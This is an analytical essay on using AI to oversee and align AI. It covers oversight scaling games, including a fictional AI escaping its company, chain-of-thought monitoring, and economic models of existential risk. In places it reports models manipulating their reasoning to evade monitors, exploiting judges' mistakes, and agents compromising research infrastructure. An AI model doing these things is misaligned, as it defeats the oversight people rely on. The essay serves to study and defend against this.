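The strong models consistently did better than their weak teachers, but not nearly as well as they could have with correct labels. The team then changed the training so that GPT-4 could keep its confident answers when they differed from the teacher's. This brought it close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. GPT-3.5 is the model between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

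This experiment gave later researchers a way to measure progress, and Anthropic's automated researchers have since closed nearly all of the gap on one small version of the problem. Even so, a better student doesn't give people a better way to judge its work. If the official in the bridge example trained an AI on unreliable verdicts about engineering reports, the AI might well learn to judge the reports better than the official could, but the official would still need some other way to find out whether it had.

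### What happens as the gap widens

A method that works when the overseer is slightly weaker may fail when it is much weaker. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly this happens. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", and rated the players with the Elo system from chess. The chance that the Guard wins is:

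P(Guard wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings for playing Guard and Houdini in each game, then compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's preferences between their answers. They expected a model to play badly until it was capable enough to understand a game, then improve steadily until it played perfectly. A simple counting game showed this pattern. For the four oversight games, they estimated how fast models improved in each role as their general ability rose. They then estimated the chance of successful oversight when the system to be overseen had a general rating 400 points above the first overseer's.

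| Game | The overseer's task | Role that gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | Overseen | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | Overseer | 9.4% |

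Debate looks by far the best, but its 51.7% success rate is close to no oversight, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success generally falls further as the capability gap grows.

These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which each model, once trusted, oversees the next. As with successive handovers, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. Whether a chain helps depends on which side has the advantage when overseer and overseen are equally capable. The table below applies the formula to a total gap of 800 points, assuming that a model's ratings as overseer and as overseen each rise one point for each point of general ability.

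| Number of steps | Evenly matched at equal ability | Overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

If oversight tasks favour neither the overseer nor the AI being overseen, adding steps to the chain only adds chances to fail. If they favour the overseer, smaller steps help until the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit of making each step easier. A developer who plans to align AI through such a chain therefore needs tasks that favour the overseer, however small the steps are.

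The percentages are a weak guide to current systems. The models were from early 2025 or before, and they misbehaved because the researchers told them to. In Wargames, another AI decided whether the escape had worked. In Backdoor Code, more capable models did better mainly because more of their altered programs ran properly, not because they hid the flaws better. Real overseers may also have advantages that these games left out, such as testing a system thousands of times before giving it any power. But the calculation treats the steps as independent, which they may not be.

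### Automated review in use

Code review is a practical example of AI-written critiques. Anthropic's automated Claude reviewer looks for security flaws and ordinary bugs. The company looked back at earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, and estimated that the reviewer could have stopped about a third of the bugs that caused them.

Those bugs had got past skilled engineers, so catching a third of them is a substantial improvement, though two-thirds are still missed. The estimate also leaves out false alarms, and engineers who see too many of those will start to ignore the reviewer.

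The estimate may not hold for newer code. Engineers wrote the code in Anthropic's analysis, but Claude now writes most of the company's new code, and a Claude reviewer may be better at finding people's mistakes than Claude's. Reviews of code are also easier to check than reviews of most safety research, because a bad enough bug eventually causes an incident and somebody traces it. Anthropic could count the bugs its reviewer would have missed only because they had already caused failures.

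### The model's written reasoning

People can also oversee a model by reading its chain of thought, or having another AI read it, for signs that the model intends to misbehave. Developers didn't plan this as a safety measure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says it is lucky that this is possible, because it was far from clear that capable AI agents would reason in ordinary language.

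The check works because developers reward the model for its final answer but not for how its reasoning looks, so it has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Similarly, students' rough working in an exam is more revealing if they know that nobody will mark it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI tried to preserve this from the start. The company hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, mainly to avoid later pressure to make that reasoning presentable.

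In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues described monitoring models' written reasoning as a promising but fragile opportunity, and noted that some misbehaviour would always go unnoticed. This monitoring is now weakening, partly because models can manipulate their written reasoning or do without it. Pachocki adds that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to avoid supervising the reasoning too.

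Training can also put pressure on a model's reasoning in less obvious ways. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several, including graders that see the reasoning by accident. It also notes that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding a certain kind of answer may change the reasoning it writes.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that safety experts were concerned a new design in OpenAI's Astra model would make it harder to control. Pachocki replied that he expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to the design. If he is right, going back to an older design would not solve the problem.

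AISI has reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might degrade. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) could report measurements from testing new models before release. Many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI has every reason to want this check to keep working, so its agreement with a government body that the check has become less effective is fairly convincing.

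Pachocki hopes to strengthen the check by combining it with monitors that have direct access to a model's internal activity. Those monitors would also be trained AI systems, and people would need a way to tell whether they were reliable.

### Whether copies count as separate overseers

Running many copies of a model is cheap, so a developer could have a hundred of them check each piece of work. Copies can play different roles. Carro and colleagues used the same model for both debaters, and Kenton and colleagues did the same for the problem-solver and critic they trained. Opposite goals gave the copies a reason to look for different things. But if a model doesn't know that older steel is weaker, neither copy will bring it up in the debate about the bridge.

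Asking the same judge repeatedly has a similar limitation. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes from their judge on every solution, both with and without a critic. This smoothed out random variation, but without the critic the model still learned to exploit the judge's consistent mistakes.

Carro and colleagues compared panels of seven AI judges after giving some judges in each panel false beliefs. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels that mixed different models from 58% to 64%. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, which could be due to chance. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not clearly improve the final accuracy of any type of panel.

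AI overseers can repeat each other's criticisms more often than human overseers do, as reviews of scientific papers show. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 expert scientists assess human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers. But an AI and a human did so only 5.1% of the time, and 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct.

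Copies of one model are best counted as one overseer making several attempts. They can catch each other's random mistakes, which may be worth the small cost of running them. A developer is more likely to catch the mistakes the model makes every time by replacing some copies with a different model or a person.

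## Will AI be put to work on safety early enough?

Better AI overseers and cheap AI researchers help only if people have time to use them. The plan depends on a period in which AI is good enough to do valuable safety work but can't yet take control from people, given their precautions. Carlsmith calls this period the "sweet spot" in *AI for AI safety*. It could last years or only weeks, or it might never come.

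### Two feedback loops

In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith defines a developer's capability frontier as the most powerful AI system it has built, and its safety range as the level of capability it knows how to make safe. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range.

AI can advance both capabilities and safety. In the capability loop, AI systems help build more capable ones. In the safety loop, AI that people can control helps them control more capable AI. Safety can keep up if the safety loop outpaces the capability loop or restrains it. For example, AI could produce forecasts that persuade companies to stop building more capable systems, or a way for them to check that their rivals have stopped too. But restraint also slows the safety loop, because researchers can use only the AI helpers they already have.

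The sweet spot might not exist, because AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful for safety. It might also be too short for developers to achieve much. Or people might fail to get good safety research out of an AI that is capable of it. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, critics who argued in 2024 that developers have to solve alignment before they can safely use AI's help, and that a step-by-step plan "never pays the cost of alignment".

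Since then, agents have improved the measured alignment of small models, and METR has judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models to be low, mainly because their capabilities are limited. AI therefore seems to have become useful for safety research that can be scored reliably while the risk is still low. It may not become useful for research that is harder to score until models are more dangerous.

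If companies will accept only a limited delay, Carlsmith sees a case for using that delay during the sweet spot, when AI can do a lot of safety work in each extra month. But he isn't sure that their willingness to delay is limited in this way. Companies and governments that have practised slowing down may find it easier the next time, and people have good reason to doubt a company that races ahead while promising to slow down at the last moment.

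Carlsmith's picture also includes only one developer. A reader of the essay objected that each developer has its own frontier and its own safety range, and that people's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had chosen simplicity over detail.

### How much work fits into the time available

Suppose a safeguard needs 200 researcher-years of work, 100 researchers are available, and dangerous AI is twelve months away. Without AI, the researchers would get halfway. If AI multiplies their output by four, they finish in six months. But if the same AI also triples the speed of capability research, dangerous AI is only four months away, and the researchers complete just 133 of the 200 researcher-years needed.

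The result depends on the ratio of the two speed-ups:

work done in time = 100 researcher-years × (safety speed-up ÷ capability speed-up)

If AI speeds up safety and capability research equally, safety researchers get exactly as much done before the deadline as they would have without AI. To finish this safeguard in time, they need AI to speed up their work at least twice as much as it speeds up capability research.

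Some evidence supports a fourfold speed-up. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR roughly estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If safety research sped up fourfold and capability progress twofold, the researchers in the example would finish on the last day. However, the poll covered research staff in general, so it is not evidence that AI helps safety research more than capability research.

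A company can change the ratio by giving more of its AI labour to safety. Suppose that the AI in the example does the work of 300 extra safety researchers, and that this is a tenth of the company's AI labour. The other nine-tenths goes to capability work and produces the threefold speed-up there. The table assumes that each speed-up grows in proportion to the AI labour behind it. In the last column, the safety speed-up is limited to fourfold because people can check only so much work.

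| Share of AI labour given to safety | Time until dangerous AI | Researcher-years of safety work, no limit on checking | Researcher-years of safety work, limited checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9 months | 80 | 80 |
| 10% | 4.0 months | 133 | 133 |
| 20% | 4.3 months | 252 | 144 |
| 50% | 5.7 months | 758 | 189 |
| 100% | 12 months | 3,100 | 400 |

If there is no limit on checking, a modest increase in the share is enough. Raising it from 10% to 20% nearly doubles the safety work and delays dangerous AI by only ten days. The researchers reach 200 researcher-years at a share of about 16%.

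When checking is limited, extra agents add nothing to safety research, and moving them there helps only by slowing capability research. The company would have to move 55% of its AI labour to get the six months it needs, and switching most of those agents off would work just as well. The most important assumption is therefore whether people can use more AI labour on safety or need more time instead.

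The order in which AI gains abilities also matters. Carlsmith worries that AI will be able to automate capability research well before it can help much with safety. If AI starts helping with safety two months late, the total in the four-month case falls from 133 researcher-years to 83. In the twelve-month case, the same delay reduces the total from 400 to 350, a much smaller proportional loss.

Some estimates are far higher. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* (2023) considers a careful group of developers who are ahead of their rivals, stop just short of danger and use all their computers for alignment research. Each month of their lead would then provide as much work as 15,000 researchers do in 15 months, or almost 19,000 researcher-years, compared with 33 in the example above. The larger figure relies on a guess, which the essay describes as more or less made up, about how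 much text a model must produce to replace a second of a researcher's time. The essay also notes that a shortage of human supervisors could reduce the total dramatically.

### Where companies will put their AI labour

AI companies already employ many people who could do alignment research, but most of those people work on making AI more capable. A company with a rival a few months behind has the same reason to assign its AI workers to capabilities work. That reason remains when the models become dangerous, because the rival will still be a few months behind.

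Capability research may also be easier to automate, because its results are easier to judge. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that companies can recover from a failed attempt to make a model more capable, whereas an alignment failure might be permanent.

OpenAI, however, has made automated alignment research an explicit priority. Pachocki writes that the company could make its models better at mathematics research but has chosen not to focus on this, because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent. But as Leike noted in 2022, a system that can do alignment research can probably make AI more capable too. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on Pachocki's essay, argues that competition pushes companies towards self-improvement. Building an automated researcher therefore doesn't determine how much of its time will go to safety.

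Outsiders can't easily find out how much AI work goes to safety. OpenAI has published a breakdown of its research agents' work, but it sorts the work by stage, such as designing, building or analysing, not by whether it is for safety. In 2023, the company did pledge a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to superalignment. Even with full access, safety work would be hard to count separately. Pachocki says that progress on alignment and monitoring has usually been intertwined with general progress. Human feedback, for instance, helped make early AI assistants both aligned and useful.

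That overlap could also help safety. Pachocki expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. If a company can't release its next model until it can monitor it, research on monitoring becomes the quickest way to a new product. This incentive is strongest for faults that embarrass the company or disrupt its work, and much weaker for faults that nobody has noticed or that the company thinks it can tolerate until after the release.

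After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI devoted most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on its most capable models, the Astra class, to testing safety and security improvements. This lasted about two and a half weeks. So a company can move resources to safety quickly, at least after something has gone visibly wrong.

### What the companies say about slowing down

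A slowdown gives the researchers more time. In the four-month case, they would need two more months to finish if AI still multiplied their output by four. A two-week pause, like OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, would add about 15 researcher-years to their 133.

OpenAI has made a general promise to slow or stop if it finds a risk unacceptable. In August it also said it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

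Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Nobody has yet built a system that could verify this, and Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It argues that if one company paused alone, this would mostly change which company was ahead. The worry is reasonable, but every leading company can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. OpenAI's commitment is more useful in a race because it doesn't depend on rivals, and the company has acted on it at least once.

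Slowing work on one model doesn't necessarily slow a company down much. On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, in the workloads OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59%, while computing power for other models rose by 17%. That rise offset about 85% of the drop, so the total fell by only about 2%. Work on weaker models may well be safer, but it can still produce ideas that make the next strong model more capable. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to computing power when new controls apply to it.

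### Defence against other AI

Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. Criminals can use AI to break into computers or perhaps to engineer pathogens, and some AI agents may pursue harmful goals of their own. Defenders would use strong, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this argument circular because the proposed defence against powerful AI is more powerful AI. Pachocki accepts that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

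The argument can still be right. If criminals will have a model next year that can break into hospital computers, it helps to have an equally good model this year to find the weaknesses first. But defenders have to get the model before attackers do and be able to act on what it finds.

Cybersecurity is a good but fairly easy test of both conditions, because software companies want to repair their products and an engineer can usually check whether a reported flaw is real. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it was so good at hacking.

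Within weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use and which often rely on volunteers. There the work slowed down at every step after the scan:

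| Step, as of May 22, 2026 | Serious flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flags a flaw that it rates as serious | 6,202 |
| People assess the flaw | 1,752 |
| They confirm that it is both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reports a serious flaw to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| The maintainers fix it | 75 |

Anthropic passed on some of the 530 flaws without a human check, at the maintainers' request. Some maintainers also asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design repairs. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average.

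Anthropic expected many more fixes to follow because most of the reports were recent, but the public record has not shown many. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings of all severities and 202 fixes. By November, there were 37,966 findings and 217 recorded fixes, increases of 45% and 7%, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

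These figures make the project look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can see only the open-source part, not the repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own software. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, while its detailed list showed 202. And many findings may not be urgent. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. But false or exaggerated alarms also take up maintainers' time, and they don't explain why confirmed flaws had to wait.

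AI also helps attackers. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves maintainers less time to repair it. So far the damage from the Glasswing flaws seems small. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws whose public catalogue entries credit Anthropic. But the defenders' head start may be short. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. Three months later, OpenAI began releasing Astra, which it rates as a critical cybersecurity risk.

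### What AI labour could not speed up

AI can both find flaws in software and write repairs. In its first three weeks, a Claude tool for business customers helped them fix more than 2,100 flaws, far more than the open-source maintainers fixed. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the businesses repairing their own code. Their engineers could accept a change and install it, whereas an outsider has to explain the flaw to a busy volunteer and wait. Users then have to install the update, which they may put off for months. A better model doesn't remove these delays, and if it finds flaws faster, more of them will be waiting for repair.

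OpenAI's main cyberdefence programme is for organisations that lack the resources to protect themselves. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the company commits $1 billion to subsidised access to its security tools, training, technical support and partnerships. The programme will begin with American water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks and nonprofits. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that such organisations have long lacked the budget, staff and time for good security.

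The subsidy mostly helps with the budget. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the billion as credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants customers to use within six months. A small water utility could use the credit to find 50 flaws in its control software and still have nobody who can test the repairs or shut down a pump to install them. Technical support and training may help, but training takes time, and OpenAI announced the programme on the same day it launched Astra.

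An AI company trying to align its next model is in some ways better placed than the utility. It has expert staff, it owns the system it wants to fix, and it can adopt a new training method without asking permission. But people still have to confirm that the method works. Project Glasswing ran short of people to check software flaws, which are easier to confirm because an engineer can reproduce them.

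## Does growing wealth lead a society to buy enough safety?

When OpenAI subsidises cyberdefence, it is using part of its wealth to protect people from AI. Some economists argue that whole societies do something similar: technology makes people richer, so they have more to lose and pay more to control its dangers.

### Why richer people pay more to stay alive

The economist Charles Jones studied this effect in *Life and Growth* (2016). A simple utility function, which gives a number for how good a year of life is, shows how it works:

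u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here c is consumption, and being dead has a utility of zero. The constant ū sets how much being alive is worth. The parameter γ (gamma) is roughly the percentage by which the benefit of one more dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. If γ is 1, the last term becomes log c.

One more dollar adds c^(−γ) to utility. Dividing the utility of a year by this amount gives the year's value in dollars, and dividing again by c gives its value as a multiple of what the person consumes in a year:

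value of a year ÷ consumption = ū × c^(γ − 1) − 1 ÷ (γ − 1)

If γ is above 1, this multiple keeps growing as people get richer. It starts at 4 in the table, roughly the figure economists use for rich countries today.

| γ | Today | Consumption doubles | Consumption quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 19 |

Suppose someone can pay to remove a 0.1% risk of losing the year. With γ at 2, they would give up about 0.4% of their consumption today, 0.9% if they were twice as rich, and 1.9% if four times as rich. With γ at 0.5, the share would fall as they got richer.

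Most estimates of γ are above 1, and health spending fits the theory. Summarizing his research in the NBER Reporter (2013), Jones suggests that much of the rise in health spending may result from economic growth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) likewise finds the data consistent with societies that "pivot to safety" as they grow richer. But people who pay for a heart operation get the benefit themselves, which isn't true of most spending to prevent a global catastrophe.

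### When danger rises and then falls

Aschenbrenner (2019) applied this reasoning to threats to human survival in a first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*. He later rebuilt the model with the economist Philip Trammell. An existential catastrophe, in their sense, is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In the December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give the chance of one as:

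δₜ = δ̄ × Aₜ^α × xₜ^β

- δₜ is the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per year at time t.
- Aₜ is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume with it.
- xₜ is the share of this potential that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but risky products.
- α is the percentage by which the hazard rises when technology advances by 1% and x stays the same.
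- β is the percentage by which the hazard falls when people cut x by 1%.
- δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale.

The model assumes that α is positive, so new technology is dangerous on balance unless people act to reduce the danger. It also assumes that β is greater than both 1 and α, so people can reduce the danger without becoming poorer. For example, with α = 1 and β = 2, if technology doubles and people spend the whole gain on safety, x halves and the hazard falls to 2 × ¼, or half, of what it was.

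The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the hazard added up over all future time. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year would add up without limit, making catastrophe eventually certain. Surviving forever is possible only if the hazard falls fast enough for X to be finite.

A planner chooses x to get the most expected utility, counting the near future more than the distant future. While people are poor, the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, safety becomes worth paying for, and x starts to fall. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually declines each year by:

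g × (β − α) × (γ − 1) ÷ (β + γ − 1)

where g is the growth rate of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example uses 2% growth, γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2 and a hazard of about 0.1% today. The hazard rises for another 25 years or so, to nearly 0.2%, and then declines, in the long run by only 0.4% a year. Humanity's chance of surviving is about 65%. Because the decline is so slow, roughly nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak. The 65% is not a forecast, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see.

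If γ is 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t. This is too slow, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, and so does the accumulated hazard. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. In both cases a catastrophe is eventually certain, even though people end up devoting nearly all their potential consumption to safety. A growing safety budget is therefore not enough to show that a society will survive.

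### Why faster growth can be safer

Growth moves a society through a series of technology levels, each with its own hazard. A society that spends ten years at a level where the hazard is 0.1% a year runs a total risk of about 1%, and getting through in five years halves that. Faster growth brings the dangerous levels sooner, so the annual hazard may rise at first even though the total risk falls. Staying at one level is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard then never declines.

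The benefit of faster growth can be small. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. Faster growth can also help because a planner who expects a richer future has more reason to protect it now.

These results depend on the danger coming from technologies that people already have, such as nuclear weapons. Building a new AI system could be dangerous in itself. To allow for this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances and ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard responds to speed. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level. With safety policy held fixed, the effects are:

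| ζ | Yearly hazard when speed doubles | Total risk over the same advances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Halves |
| 0.5 | Rises 41% | Falls 29% |
| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 2 | Quadruples | Doubles |

Jones's models use ζ = 1, which makes the risk work like Russian roulette. If ten experiments each have a 1% chance of killing everyone, people have about a 90% chance of surviving all ten, whether they take one year or ten. They can lower the risk by skipping some experiments, but not by only changing when they run them.

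A good planner would respond to faster experiments with stricter safety measures. With those measures in place, a brief acceleration lowers total risk in the model as long as ζ is below 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1), which is 5 in the example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect, because it lets one safety measure cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does work that way, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Checking AI research is more like providing protective equipment, because ten new training methods take about ten times as much checking as one.

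The newest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". That rate can also have a limit. In a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, they explain that faster growth increases the risk from experimenting if that risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. 2PM takes the paper to mean that caution should never involve slowing down, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. The 2024 version also describes broad growth, in which vaccines and disease detection speed up along with everything else, which is different from a company accelerating only AI.

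### Whether pollution followed the curve

Nobody can compare extinction rates in rich and poor civilisations, so the closest evidence comes from pollution. In *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995), Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger compared air and river pollution in countries with different incomes. Most kinds of pollution rose as poor countries grew and then fell, usually starting before average income reached $8,000 a year in 1985 dollars. Economists call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve. Grossman and Krueger attributed the fall mainly to the stricter rules that richer citizens demanded, and did not think it was automatic.

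The statistics turned out to be fragile. In 2002 William Harbaugh, Arik Levinson and David Wilson re-examined the air pollution data, using corrected and additional measurements. They found that the shape of the curve depended heavily on which cities and years they included and which equation they fitted, and they found little evidence that several important pollutants rose and then fell as incomes grew. In 2004 David Stern criticised much of the research for not accounting for trends over time in both income and pollution. Two series with trends can appear closely related even if neither affects the other.

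Some pollutants don't follow the curve, or start to fall only at much higher incomes. Household waste generally increases with income. Carbon dioxide emissions kept rising at incomes where many countries had already cleaned up their city air, but have since fallen in a number of rich countries.

Smoke is visible, harms the city that produces it, and clears soon after the city acts. A tonne of carbon dioxide does most of its harm to people in other countries and later decades. The risk of an AI catastrophe is more like carbon dioxide in this respect, and people may not get a second chance to respond. Even if the curve for smoke is real, it is weak evidence that wealth alone would bring AI risk down in time.

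### How much risk AI is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for the growth AI might bring. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. When should people stop using it?

If γ is 1, another year of growth adds 0.10 to people's utility, while the risk reduces their expected utility by 1%. They should therefore continue until utility reaches 10. If it starts at 6, meaning that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, this takes 40 years. Consumption is then about 55 times higher, and the total chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. Jones himself found it surprising that people with these preferences would take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

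The acceptable risk is very sensitive to γ. In later slides, Jones (2025) reports that it falls to about 2% when γ is 2 or 3. At those values utility has a ceiling, so even a 50-fold rise in consumption can't make people much better off. Larger risks may become worth taking again if AI also saves lives, because people would then be weighing one risk of death against another. A forum extension of *The AI Dilemma* points out that economies can also grow without AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

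These results are a problem for anyone who wants to accept danger now and let future wealth pay for safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, wealth leads to enough safety only if γ is above 1. But if γ is well above 1, extra wealth is worth little risk. In a survey that Jones cites, more than 2,500 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% or 10% for the existential risk from AI, depending on the question. Both figures are well above the 2% that a society with γ at 2 or 3 would accept for growth.

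### How much to spend on reducing the risk

If AI is coming anyway, people still have to decide how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million per life that American agencies use when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the US GDP per person of about $85,000. People would pay this once to protect all their remaining years, so the cost could be spread over a decade or two.

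How much they should pay also depends on what the money achieves. Jones derives this rule for the best share of income to spend, s:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more. With deliberately low values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years' consumption for the value of life, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

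Jones's full model gives much higher figures. It assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1% in ten years' time. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. Across a wide range of assumptions, the best level averages more than 8% of GDP and is at least 1% in most cases. These figures give no weight to future generations. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%.

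Under Jones's main assumptions, even this much spending would leave most of the danger in place. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years' GDP. That removes about two-thirds of the half of the risk that spending can remove, so the risk falls from 1% to about 0.67%. This is well worth the cost if lives are worth $10 million each. But "enough" in an economic model means that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, and people can reach that point while still in considerable danger.

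### Who decides how much to spend

All these models assume that someone chooses on behalf of everyone who bears the risk. In practice, individuals and countries have an incentive to let others pay. One per cent of GDP is about $850 per American. An American who paid that alone would bear the whole cost but share the tiny reduction in risk with eight billion people. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) argues that markets and governments are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction, because the benefits go to the whole world and to future generations.

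The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. One per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion. Ord's figure is old, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it leaves out a lot, including income people forgo because of regulation. Still, the gap is so wide that it is hard to blame the low spending on a lack of money. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

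When firms compete, greater wealth can increase the danger, an effect that a model with a single planner can't capture. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect to lose by reaching AGI. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes disaster more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below that size. Firms may also have reasons to break promises about safety once they are rich.

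Governments compete too, and a comment in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how much people consume. The US nuclear stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in the 1960s, when the country was richer than it had ever been.

### Whether the money works, and how soon

The models also assume that money can buy protection. If β were no greater than α in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people could not keep the hazard falling without giving up ever more of their existing consumption. According to a summary of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, he objected that Aschenbrenner's earlier model made consumption the source of the danger, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version partly addresses this objection by making the hazard depend directly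 on technology. But it still assumes that safety spending can outpace technology, and nobody has measured α or β for AI.

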